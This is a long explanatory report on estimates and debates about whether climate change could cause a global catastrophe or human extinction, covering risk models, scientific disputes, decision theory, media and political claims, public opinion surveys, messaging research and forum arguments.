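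Forecasting tournaments haven't produced an estimate of the chance that climate change will cause a global catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how likely it was that, before 2100, some disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer was 20% among subject experts and 9% among superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. The organisers asked separately about AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but not about climate change. Surveys of climate scientists are usually about how much warming they expect. In 2024, for example, almost four in five of the 380 IPCC scientists who answered a Guardian survey expected at least 2.5 °C.

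### A chain of multiplied guesses

Halstead models war on the assumption that climate change endangers humanity only by making India more likely to fight Pakistan or China. The model leaves out wars between the United States and China or Russia, whose main disputes have little to do with the climate. Most of the danger in the model comes from what states at war might build or release, such as AI systems, engineered diseases and unforeseen technologies.

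A simplified version for India and Pakistan looks like this:

risk = W × P × C × K

- W is the chance that war between great powers causes an existential catastrophe this century.
- P is the share of that danger that comes from India and Pakistan.
- C is the share of their risk of war that comes from civil conflict.
- K is the share of that civil conflict that climate change causes.

In the pessimistic case, Halstead sets C at 20% and K at a third. P varies from 10% to 30% depending on the technology, so 20% is a fair middle value. For W, *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* suggests 1 to 2%, and the upper end gives:

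0.02 × 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,750

Halstead's own pessimistic total is higher, at 1 in 1,000, but the full model has more inputs and also includes war between India and China. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two of the simplified inputs by a factor of ten.

| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 3,750 |
| K is 3.3% instead of 33% | 1 in 37,500 |
| K is 3.3% and W is 0.2% | 1 in 375,000 |
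| W is 20% | 1 in 375 |

Two tenfold changes can move the answer by a factor of 100, which is the gap between Halstead's best guess and pessimistic estimate. Tenfold or larger disagreements are normal here. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a range of 0.05% to 2% for W, a factor of forty. In the studies Halstead compares, estimates of how much Indian income would be lost with 4 °C of warming range from 8% to 80%, and that loss affects how much civil conflict to expect.

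P, C and K are shares, so they can't exceed 100%. The true value of K can be at most three times its pessimistic value, but it could easily be a tenth of that value. So if the model's structure is right, the pessimistic estimate is more likely to be far too high than far too low.

The model's structure is the bigger worry, because it covers only one way climate change could cause an existential catastrophe. If climate change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one in some other way, the total risk would be about a hundred times Halstead's best guess. Halstead warns about false precision, but argues that people who refuse to use numbers still judge some dangers more important than others. Writing the numbers down at least lets others see which ones they disagree with.

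### Whether scientists neglect the worst cases

In August 2022, Kemp and colleagues wrote in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that climate catastrophe was "dangerously underexplored". They cited two studies by Florian Jehn and colleagues, who used software to count how often IPCC reports mention different levels of warming. The first found that warming of 3 °C or more received too little coverage for its likelihood. The second found that coverage had shifted over time towards 2 °C and below. Kemp and colleagues also cited a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% of which had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

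They blame this partly on the Paris Agreement, which made 1.5 and 2 °C the obvious temperatures to study, and partly on a scientific culture in which people fear looking alarmist. Counting mentions is a crude test, since 4 °C can appear often in a report that contains little about it. But 3 °C is a real possibility, since in Hausfather's runs for current policies, the world is only slightly more likely to stay below it in 2100 than to exceed it.

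That October the journal published a letter by Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that scientists should study catastrophe, but argued that extreme scenarios already dominate research. Two of these, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on the impacts of climate change. Pielke's longer account of the dispute, *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, estimated that researchers published about 20 studies a day using those two scenarios in 2022.

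Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, rightly answered that counting uses of high-emissions scenarios does not measure how much researchers study catastrophe. Researchers can use RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, to project wheat yields in 2080 without studying whether any government would fall. The literature can therefore rely too much on scenarios with implausibly high coal use and still cover famine and state failure too little.

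Pielke also accused Kemp and colleagues of using old data when they wrote that the world was on track for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. More recent analyses at the time gave lower estimates. But Hausfather's 2026 range for current policies is 2.2 to 3.9 °C, almost the same as the range Pielke rejected.

### Whether warnings do harm

Burgess and colleagues also argue that exaggerated warnings can lead to cruel or reckless policies. Their best example is the fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. They also mention Sri Lanka, where a sudden ban on synthetic fertiliser in 2021 helped cause a farming crisis. This example is weaker because, by their own account, the government was worried about pollution rather than the end of civilisation. They suggest that talk of catastrophe may be damaging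 young people's mental health too, and cite a survey in which 45% said thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives. The survey can't separate the effect of exaggeration from that of accurate bad news.

Kemp and colleagues reply that false reassurance is dangerous too, and that careful research should frighten people less than speculation does. They want citizens to deliberate about extreme risks instead of leaving the response to panicked governments. They cite "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would darken the sky, as a hopeful precedent, and credit it with encouraging disarmament. Pielke cites the historian Lawrence Badash, who found that the Reagan administration used the theory to justify its arms build-up. Both accounts may be true, since Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had spurred Soviet leaders to act.

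### One failure or five

The exchange also produced a dispute about arithmetic. Kemp and colleagues divide climate risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. Suppose that each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome. If one failure is enough, the chance of catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Pielke calls this "a simple math mistake" and multiplies the five chances of failure instead, which gives 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. Each calculation is correct under its own assumption. Kemp and colleagues assume that any one failure causes a catastrophe, while Pielke assumes that all five layers have to fail.

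Neither assumption is very realistic. Very high emissions would not cause a catastrophe if the climate turned out to be insensitive and societies coped well. But a fragile world might collapse at moderate warming, even without extreme emissions. If a catastrophe takes at least two failures, the same 1% inputs give a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

The layers also affect one another, as Kemp and colleagues point out. If failures tend to happen together, several at once are more likely than calculated here, but the chance of at least one is below 4.9%. Kemp and colleagues chose the 99% as an illustration, so the 5% is not an estimate of the actual risk.

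### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of disaster could outweigh everything else in the economics of climate change. His "dismal theorem" concerns *fat tails*, where the probability falls only slowly as the possible outcomes get worse. Climate sensitivity may have a fat tail, because the evidence makes very high values unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

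Weitzman also assumed that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, without any limit. A simple formula with this property is:

welfare = −1 ÷ income

If today's income is 1, losing nine tenths of it lowers welfare from −1 to −10, a loss of 9. The table multiplies such losses by invented probabilities. Each row is a hundred times less likely than the one above in the thin-tailed case, and five times less likely in the fat-tailed case.

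| Income left | Welfare loss | Thin tail: chance | Chance × loss | Fat tail: chance | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.40 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 | 0.008% | 0.80 |

The expected loss stays close to 0.1 with the thin tail, however many rows are added. With the fat tail, each new row adds about twice as much as the last, so the expected loss grows without limit, even though the total chance of an outcome in that tail is only 1.25%.

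Taken literally, this would mean that people should give up almost everything they own to make the most extreme outcomes slightly less likely. Weitzman did not recommend that. He thought the infinite answer showed how much depends on those outcomes, which most economic models handled badly.

William Nordhaus objected in 2011 that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is very fat, people are extremely averse to the worst losses, and society can't learn and change course in time. But people would notice if the planet were warming much faster than expected, and they would have some decades to respond. The reasoning would also give infinite weight to any other danger with a fat enough tail, so it couldn't help a government choose between them.

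Nordhaus is right that the infinite expected loss comes from the assumptions. In the table, the expected loss is about 0.3 if income can never fall below a hundredth of today's level, and about 1.5 if the floor is a ten-thousandth. Nobody has data on where the floor lies, so Weitzman's more modest point still holds. The finite supply of fossil fuels puts some limit on the temperature, but there is no similar evidence on how badly societies would cope with it.

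Less extreme versions of the argument also matter for policy. Kemp and colleagues cite studies that added tipping points to economic models. One found a 10% chance that tipping points would double the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, and another found that they could raise the best carbon price eightfold.

### Averages and worst cases

Economists usually compare policies by *expected value*, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The *minimax* rule ignores probabilities and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Kemp and colleagues think minimax suits climate policy because nobody knows the real probabilities, or even the full range of outcomes.

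Suppose a cautious policy costs 3% of income and prevents a catastrophe that would cost 60%. Expected value favours the policy only if the chance of the catastrophe is above 5%, because 5% of 60 is 3. A welfare formula like Weitzman's, which gives extra weight to severe losses, lowers the threshold to about 2%. Minimax favours the cautious policy however small the chance of catastrophe.

Minimax is also hard to apply, because cautious policies have worst cases of their own. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one worse. And if human extinction is possible whatever a government does, every policy has the same worst case, so minimax can't be used to rank them. Kemp and colleagues also mention a compromise, from a British government review of the economics of biodiversity, that would rank decisions by a weighted sum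 of their best and worst outcomes, although someone would still have to choose the weights.

Another approach is to limit the chance of ruin, as regulators do for insurance companies. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) notes that British rules allow an insurer at most a 1 in 200 chance of ruin in any year, and that large reinsurers, which insure other insurers, typically aim for about 1 in 5,000. It defines climate ruin as warming of 4 °C or more, and concludes that the world accepts a higher risk than insurers do. In Hausfather's runs, current policies give about a 3% chance of 4 °C by 2100, six times the yearly limit for British insurers.

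But this compares an annual risk with a risk over most of a century. An insurer at the legal limit, with a 1 in 200 risk of failing each year, would have about a 31% chance of failing by 2100. A cautious reinsurer that accepts a 1 in 5,000 risk each year would have a 1.5% chance. The world's 3% risk over the same period is far below the first figure and about twice the second.

Bettis and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that an insurer can raise its prices next year, whereas past emissions keep warming the planet for centuries. One insurer can also fail while the rest of the industry survives. But it is far from certain that 4 °C of warming would mean ruin, and Bettis and colleagues acknowledge that standard economic models don't predict it.

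### Same evidence, different conclusions

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about where the burden of proof lies. 80,000 Hours finds it reassuring that nothing in the IPCC's latest report suggests that civilisation will be destroyed. Kemp and colleagues reply that the IPCC had very few studies of catastrophe to assess. A lack of evidence for catastrophe is reassuring only if researchers have looked for it thoroughly. Scientists have thoroughly studied whether a runaway greenhouse effect could happen, but hardly anyone has modelled how two failed harvests and a debt crisis would affect nuclear-armed states.

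80,000 Hours also argues that unknown factors should mostly cancel out, since some would make things better than expected and others worse. It takes this idea from the IPCC's work on climate sensitivity, where several independent kinds of evidence agree, but no comparable evidence exists for wars or state failure.

How much precaution makes sense depends on its cost. Research on extreme risks costs very little, and both sides of the 2022 exchange support it, so even someone who accepts a risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 can think it worthwhile. A policy that would keep poor countries poor is much harder to justify with such a small chance, particularly because poverty makes people more vulnerable to the climate.

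Estimates of how climate change compares with other dangers also conflict. Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, about 3% for engineered pandemics, and 0.1% each for nuclear war and climate change. 80,000 Hours rates climate change as less than a tenth as likely to cause extinction as either nuclear war or pandemics. All of these figures are judgements too, and those for the other dangers could as easily be wrong by a factor of ten as those for climate change.

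A low ranking also doesn't have to mean a low risk. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) says the charity ranks problems by how much good additional work would do, given what others already spend. It estimates that the world spends over $640 billion a year on climate change and about $1 billion on preventing catastrophic pandemics. Much of the climate money buys power stations and railways that earn a return, so the gap in spending purely on risk reduction is smaller than these figures suggest. 80,000 Hours still lists climate change among its seven core problems in 2026. Halstead also thinks additional money should go to other dangers, and wants them to receive as much attention as climate change does, without taking any away from it.

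The ranking also depends on how much weight future lives get. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive today amounts to 830,000 deaths on average. Bressler's model projects 9 million extra deaths by 2100 from 2.4 °C of warming, so someone who cares mainly about people alive in this century should worry more about those deaths than about extinction. For someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might live in the next million years, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction could matter more than all other harm from climate change.

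## How politicians, campaigners and the press present the question

Most people meet this debate through headlines, speeches and protests, which rarely include probabilities. The claims that spread furthest, whether of doom or reassurance, usually start from something real, such as a climate scenario or a scientist's remark, but people drop some of the original conditions as they repeat them.

### Scenarios that turned into forecasts

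In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", an essay by the journalist David Wallace-Wells about famine, lethal heat and war on a much hotter planet. It became the most-read article in the magazine's history. The title was stronger than the essay's claim that parts of the Earth would probably become close to uninhabitable by 2100 if people did not change course. Wallace-Wells wrote that he was describing where the planet was heading without aggressive action, not predicting what would happen.

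Wallace-Wells's essay mistakenly took about 4 °C by 2100 as the middle estimate for a world without such action, and some passages considered 8 °C. The 4 °C came from RCP8.5, and many scientists made the same mistake at the time by calling that scenario "business as usual".

More than a dozen scientists reviewed the essay for Climate Feedback, a website where researchers check press coverage, and rated its credibility as low overall. One clear error was the claim that new satellite data showed the planet warming more than twice as fast as scientists had thought. A research team had only corrected one satellite record, which brought it closer to what thermometers on the ground already showed. The magazine fixed the passage and published a version with sources. The climate scientist Michael Mann co-wrote an article calling doomsday scenarios as harmful as denial, while defenders of the essay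 thought the public had heard too little about the worst cases.

In 2022 Wallace-Wells wrote in *The New York Times* that expected warming had fallen by almost half in five years, thanks mainly to cheap renewable energy and political pressure. Part of that fall was real, but Hausfather and colleagues estimated that more than half of the gap in projected warming between RCP8.5 and current policies was never likely to happen.

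Vice made a similar mistake in June 2019, when its headline announced a "high likelihood of human civilization coming to an end" within 30 years. People shared the article more than 70,000 times on Facebook, according to Piper (2019) in *Will climate change kill everyone — or just lots and lots of people?* The source was a report for an Australian think tank by Ian Dunlop, a former fossil fuel executive, and David Spratt. Their report described one scenario, in which warming reaches 3 °C by 2050, and attached the "high likelihood" to "high-end scenarios", a condition that Vice left out.

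That changes the claim a great deal. Suppose that a high-end scenario has a 5% chance of happening, and that civilisation has an 80% chance of ending if it does:

0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

Collapse is highly likely if the scenario occurs, but the overall chance of collapse by that route is only 4%. Someone could reasonably find 4% terrifying, but it would be wrong to call it a high likelihood.

Six scientists reviewed the report and the article, again for Climate Feedback. Richard Betts, who studies climate impacts at the University of Exeter, said the article overstated the report, which had itself overstated the research. For example, according to the report, more than half of humanity would face over 20 days a year of heat that people cannot survive. Piper explains that the underlying study counted any conditions in which at least one person was likely to die.

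Spratt agreed that much of the coverage was "over-the-top and often misleading" but defended the report's method, arguing that sensible risk management means examining the worst feasible outcome and trying to prevent it. This is a good reason to study a scenario of 3 °C by 2050, but it doesn't support the separate claim that 3 °C may end civilisation. For that claim, Spratt cited remarks by the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and by Guterres. Vice later published a rebuttal and changed the headline to say that the end of civilisation would be "starting within 30 years", but kept the claim that this was highly likely.

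### "12 years to save the planet"

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5 °C of warming. In the scenarios that kept warming to about that level, global net carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached zero around 2050. The year 2030 was 12 years away, and *The Guardian* reported that the world had 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe. Three months later the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people felt the world would end in 12 years unless politicians dealt with climate change. She later said she had not meant it literally, but by then many people were repeating the deadline as if scientists had set it.

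The IPCC had described what meeting a particular target would require. It gave no date after which action would be useless, as Walker (2019) points out in *No Scientific Cliff Edge Of 12 Years To Save Planet*. Walker adds that even the report's example of a very bad future has enough food for everyone in 2100, though poverty reaches new highs. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an example of a bad outcome doesn't set a limit on how bad things could get. Myles Allen, who helped write the IPCC report, asked protesters in 2019 to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. Allen wrote that the IPCC had not drawn a line at 1.5 °C beyond which there were "climate dragons".

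The cost of missing the deadline can be estimated. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C, so a year of delay adds:

40 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.02 °C

Twelve years of delay would add a little over 0.2 °C of warming. That is serious, and it would make the loss of coral reefs and ice sheets more likely, but the thirteenth year would do about as much harm as the twelfth. Some parts of the climate system probably do have tipping points, which complicates this, but nobody knows exactly where they are, and nothing links them to 2030.

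The target is now out of reach, at least for some decades. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new emissions scenarios, says that warming peaks at about 1.7 °C even in the lowest of them (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*, Carbon Brief). Anyone who took the slogan literally may conclude that it is too late to do anything, or that the scientists raised a false alarm.

### "Inevitable collapse"

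Some campaigners had already concluded that it was too late. In July 2018 Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, published a paper called "Deep Adaptation". He published it independently after an academic journal's reviewers asked for major changes. Bendell wrote that he had chosen to interpret the evidence as showing "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction". He asked readers to think about what they most wanted to keep, what they should give up and what older ways of living they might restore. Hundreds of thousands of people downloaded the paper, and some changed jobs or moved to the countryside.

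The wording "chosen to interpret" is unusually candid, because the evidence in the paper doesn't establish that collapse is inevitable. In 2020 Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt, who were sympathetic to climate protest, published a long critique. They objected that Bendell had relied on a few scientists who expected a sudden, huge release of methane from the Arctic, which most specialists consider very unlikely. They also objected that he had treated "non-linear" change as unstoppable, and that his main conclusion was about societal collapse but the paper contained very little evidence about how societies fail.

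Bendell revised the paper that year to make it clearer that the inevitability of collapse was his personal belief. He has also argued that accepting collapse can free people to act, and that many readers became more politically active afterwards. That may be true of those readers, but Nicholas and colleagues feared that others would become less active, since people who are certain of collapse have less reason to try to prevent it.

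### Six billion deaths

Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement founded in Britain in 2018, brought talk of collapse to a much larger audience. Its co-founder Roger Hallam told the BBC in August 2019 that climate change would kill six billion people this century, and that the science predicted this. Climate Feedback checked the claim and found no study that supported it. Six billion is about seventy times the highest modelled total, Bressler's 83 million. That October, Zion Lights, then a spokesperson for the movement, conceded under questioning by another BBC interviewer that some scientists disputed similar claims.

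People who defended the figure often cited Rockström's remark about how few people a planet 4 °C warmer could support. *The Guardian* had misheard the remark and first quoted it as "a billion people or even half of that". It corrected "a billion" to "eight billion" only in November 2019, six months after printing it, which raised the lower end of his estimate from half a billion to four billion.

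The movement's protests may still have had some effect. Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges in central London in April 2019, Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May, and in June the government wrote its target of net-zero emissions by 2050 into law. It is hard to know how much credit the protesters deserve, because Greta Thunberg's school strikes were spreading at the same time and the government's official advisers had recommended the target.

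### The Gates memo

In October 2025, shortly before the COP30 climate talks in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo called "Three Tough Truths About Climate". Gates has invested heavily in clean energy and in health programmes for poor countries. He rejected the view that climate change will devastate civilisation within a few decades and wrote that it "will not lead to humanity's demise". Rich countries were cutting aid for vaccines at the time, and Gates asked governments to judge climate spending by how much it improves people's lives.

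The evidence on extinction supports Gates's sentence about humanity's demise. He also made the much stronger claim that people will be able to live and thrive in most places on Earth for the foreseeable future. He supported this partly with a finding by the Climate Impact Lab, a research group, that expected economic growth would reduce projected deaths from climate change by more than half. That reduction depends on the growth taking place, which is least certain in the hot, poor countries where most of the deaths would be. Gates also reasons mainly from likely levels of warming, so his memo does little to address worries about an unlikely chain of failed harvests and wars.

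Climate scientists were divided. Chris Field of Stanford University thought it was worth discussing whether the usual framing was too pessimistic, but wanted to invest in both long-term and short-term goals. Kristie Ebi, a health researcher, agreed that climate talks should focus on health and well-being. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton University thought the choice between cutting emissions and helping the poor was a false one. Mann said that Gates had it backwards, arguing that nothing threatens developing countries more than climate change.

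Mann's objection is too strong for the next decade or two, when malaria, tuberculosis and malnutrition will almost certainly kill far more people than warming. But Gates's argument for putting vaccines first depends on a fixed budget, and a government that cuts spending on solar power may use the money for tax cuts instead of vaccines.

President Donald Trump responded to Bill Gates's memo by declaring victory over the "Climate Change Hoax" and saying that Gates had admitted being completely wrong. But in the memo, Gates calls climate change a serious problem and asks for more investment in clean technology.

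### Trump's posts on the retired scenario

Trump read another change as an admission of error in 2026, after the scenario designers left out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. On 16 May Trump wrote that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" On 23 November he wrote that the IPCC had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" its climate science, and added: "No more catastrophic predictions. GONE! GONE! GONE!" (Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026) quotes the November post.)

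Both posts contain the same errors. The IPCC neither designed nor retired the scenario. It pointed out in a statement, quoted by McSweeney and colleagues, that it does not own any of the scenarios. Yandell (2026) writes in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’* that the withdrawal described in November, just after the year's UN climate talks had failed, did not happen, and that Trump was probably distorting the same update as in May.

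A scenario also can't be wrong in the way that a forecast can. In FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, Van Vuuren compares the scenarios to a driver's range of possible arrival times. It makes sense for a driver setting out to allow for a traffic jam. If the road turns out to be clear, the latest possible arrival time becomes earlier, but the driver was not wrong to consider the later one. Similarly, the range of possible emissions in 2100 has narrowed at both the high and low ends in the fifteen years since RCP8.5 came out.

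The comparison is fair to the people who designed the scenarios but a little generous to some who used them. For years many researchers and journalists in effect told the public that RCP8.5 was the expected outcome. Trump's administration had made this criticism more accurately in an executive order of May 2025, which correctly said that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as likely. The posts a year later turned a complaint about how people had used one scenario into a claim that the science had collapsed.

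The press then spread the mistake about the IPCC. According to McSweeney and colleagues, the *New York Post* reported that the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and the Daily Caller reported much the same. Fox News wrote that the IPCC's worst-case scenarios included possible extinctions on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs, although an emissions scenario contains only emissions and the assumptions behind them. Some of Trump's critics also got it wrong, including Raw Story, which mocked the president for having the basic facts wrong and then said that the IPCC had retired the scenario in May. Media Matters made the same mistake in the title *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*.

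FactCheck.org asked the White House whether Trump meant that climate change is not a serious problem. A spokeswoman replied that Democrats and others had made "bogus" claims that people would destroy the planet, and that energy policies based on those claims had caused blackouts and high prices. The reply did not answer the question, but it shows how people who oppose any climate policy can use exaggerated warnings to support their case.

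### The proposed change to the National Climate Assessment

On 25 August 2026 the US government proposed to amend the fifth National Climate Assessment, which came out in 2023. The law requires a new assessment at least every four years, and officials use it to plan for floods, heat and rising seas.

Dessler writes that the Trump administration's proposed change to the national climate report would basically remove references to the highest emissions scenarios, whereas Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) write in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that it would add caveats calling the worst-case projections "implausible". The notice also tells federal agencies not to use those scenarios to describe "expected, likely, central, or business-as-usual conditions", according to an excerpt in SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*.

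In The Daily Wire, a supporter of the amendment argues that scientists designed the high scenarios as stress tests for climate models, and that people gradually came to treat them as the expected future. The supporter adds that many chapters of the assessment rely on futures that are no longer plausible, and that officials who plan for them will make bad decisions. For example, a town that builds a sea wall it turns out not to need has less money for schools.

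*Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Kopp, 2026) accepts the first half of this argument. Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, cites projections that give emissions a 0.5% chance of causing as much heating as RCP8.5 by 2100. But the assessment already labels the scenario "Very High" and calls a much milder one "Intermediate". Kopp also objects that a scenario can be unlikely and still relevant to policy.

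The government's critics also have a point about consistency. If plausibility were the only concern, both ends of the assessment's range of scenarios would need a warning. Yet Pacenza and colleagues report that the amendment asks for no caveat on the low end, even though Kopp's figures make the "Very Low" scenario even less likely than the "Very High" one. An official who trusted the most hopeful scenario could build a sea wall too low.

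In *Review of the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023), the National Academies praised the draft's new labels but asked for consistent use of them beyond the opening chapters.

Many of the objections concern procedure. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists*, California's attorney general complains that the proposal doesn't identify who wrote and reviewed it. Kopp thinks the sixth assessment should deal with the new scenarios, but the government stopped work on that edition in April 2025 and dismissed the people drafting it. Public comments closed on 9 September 2026, and by early December there were no reports of a final decision.

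### What the public believes

In Hickman and colleagues' 2021 survey of 10,000 young people, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". The share ranged from just over 40% in Nigeria and Finland to almost three quarters in India and the Philippines.

Respondents saw the phrase "climate change makes me think" followed by a series of statements, nearly all of them bleak, and could answer "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say". They could not answer "possibly", and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The survey was online, so in India and Nigeria it missed many poor and rural people. However, the researchers set quotas for age, sex and region, and people did not know the topic when they agreed to take part, so the survey did not attract only the most worried.

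People can also mean different things by "doomed". At least three in ten of those who called humanity doomed did not report being hesitant to have children because of climate change, even if all of the 39% who were hesitant also called humanity doomed. Some of them may have been expressing anger or sadness rather than predicting extinction.

In 2017, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked Americans how likely global warming was to cause human extinction. About 39% put the odds at 50% or higher. Published estimates of that risk are hundreds or thousands of times lower, so a large share of the public seems to hold a more extreme view than almost any researcher who has estimated it.

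Pollsters have since mostly asked about threats, and the answers are harder to interpret. In a Gallup poll in March 2025, a record 48% of Americans expected global warming to pose a serious threat to them or their way of life in their lifetime. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries that spring whether climate change was a major threat to their country, and a median of 67% said yes. Someone who expects more floods and higher food prices could give the same answer as someone who expects collapse, so these results can't show which view is more common.

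### Whether fear or hope changes behaviour

Campaigners who frighten people usually believe that fear leads to action, while their critics believe it leads to despair. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found some support for the critics. They gave 97 American students a news article about global warming that ended either with dire consequences or with possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is fair, the dire ending increased doubt that warming was real. The experiment was small and measured beliefs rather than behaviour.

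Research on other subjects has found more support for using frightening messages. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, totalling over 27,000 people. Most of the samples came from studies of health messages, such as warnings about smoking. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, so the typical person who saw one scored higher on these measures than about 61% of those who had not. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do. These findings may apply less to climate change, because nobody can stop it alone, while a smoker can remove much of the danger by quitting.

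In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published the largest experiment on climate messages, which tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The table shows the best result for each of the four things they measured, compared with a control group.

| Outcome | Most effective approach | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel close and personal | +2.3 percentage points |
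| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6 percentage points |
| Willingness to share information online | Frightening facts about the consequences | +12.1 percentage points |
| Effort to have trees planted | None | No increase |

For the last measure, participants could earn real trees by doing a tedious task, checking rows of numbers. No approach made them do more of it, and several made them do less. The test lasted a single sitting, so it can't show what years of frightening news do to people. Still, the 12-point effect on sharing is several times larger than any other, which helps explain how the Vice article reached so many readers.

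Messages about solutions may be better at encouraging political action. Danielle Goldwert and colleagues tested 17 approaches on more than 31,000 Americans and reported in 2025 that the most effective messages told people that acting together works and feels good. Those messages raised measures of advocacy, such as donating to a campaign or contacting a politician, by up to about 10 percentage points.

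## How the question is argued on internet forums

People on internet forums can answer one another point by point, which they can't do in speeches or headlines. Users of two of the sites discussed here, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), have argued about climate change and extinction for years. LessWrong is about careful reasoning, and the EA Forum belongs to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of their users think that AI or engineered diseases threaten humanity more than climate change does. The third site, the Straight Dope Message Board, is for general discussion. The people who post on these sites are not a representative sample of the public, so their threads show how people argue but not how common each view is.

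### An argument about what a report left out

In August 2022 Halstead posted a summary of *Climate Change & Longtermism* on the EA Forum under the title *Climate change and longtermism: new book-length report*. The post drew more than 160 comments. When it had about 60, one user complained that hardly any discussed the report's technical content.

A commenter, Gideon, asked why Halstead's report never mentioned systemic or cascading risks, and why it left out several papers on climate catastrophe, including *Climate Endgame*. Halstead replied that *Climate Endgame* had come out only two weeks earlier, that he had answered the other papers' claims without naming them, and that cascading risks would not change his conclusions. He argued that every risk is either direct or indirect, so if he had assessed both kinds correctly, he had assessed the total risk.

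A second critic, writing as A.C.Skraeling, answered that one could also sort dangers by whether their names have an odd or even number of letters. Halstead accepted the comparison, reasoning that someone who correctly assessed all the viruses whose names have an odd number of letters, and then all the others, would have assessed the risk from viruses.

He was right about the logic, but a complete set of headings doesn't help with a danger nobody has thought to list under them. Halstead's numerical model of indirect risk covers only war between great powers. A debt crisis that spreads from country to country is also an indirect risk, but the model doesn't include it.

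Halstead then asked for a concrete cascade that the report had not already discussed. Gideon later described one in which countries adapt to warming with new and fragile technology, farming becomes concentrated in fewer regions, and disaster then strikes one or more of them. Another user later said it was worrying that Halstead had not answered.

### "Humans can live anywhere"

Around 2019, a LessWrong user asked whether the science supported Extinction Rebellion's case for impending collapse. The first answer ruled out extinction on the grounds that "low tech humans can survive everywhere from the jungle to the arctic".

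This is a strong argument against extinction, but people who live without farming or industry need a great deal of land. Before farming began, the world probably had fewer than 10 million people, or about 0.1% of today's population. If only that many survived climate change, humanity would not be extinct, but the loss would be about four times the threshold for a global catastrophe.

The same answer did treat collapse as a separate question, with a guess that warming might reduce world output by 10% and that new technology would probably make everything fine within a few decades. This guess has much weaker evidence behind it than the claim that some people could survive in the Arctic, but a reader could easily think the two are equally well supported.

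### "We will grow food further north"

The Straight Dope thread *Speculating on how much time we really have left* (2026) began with a poster who expected society to start failing before warming reached 3 °C. In reply, another poster argued that civilisation had survived the Black Death, that farming would improve in Canada and the northern United States, and that people could live on a small fraction of the world's farmland:

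8 billion people × 1 million kilocalories a year ÷ 15 million kilocalories per acre ≈ 530 million acres

The poster compared this with 12 billion acres of farmland, but about two thirds of that is pasture. The poster's yield figure is also roughly what American farmers get from maize. The average cereal field worldwide produces closer to 6 million kilocalories per acre, so feeding everyone would take about 1.3 billion acres, or a third of all cropland. The poster was still right that the world is not close to a physical limit on food, but the calculation leaves out who would get the food, which determines whether people starve.

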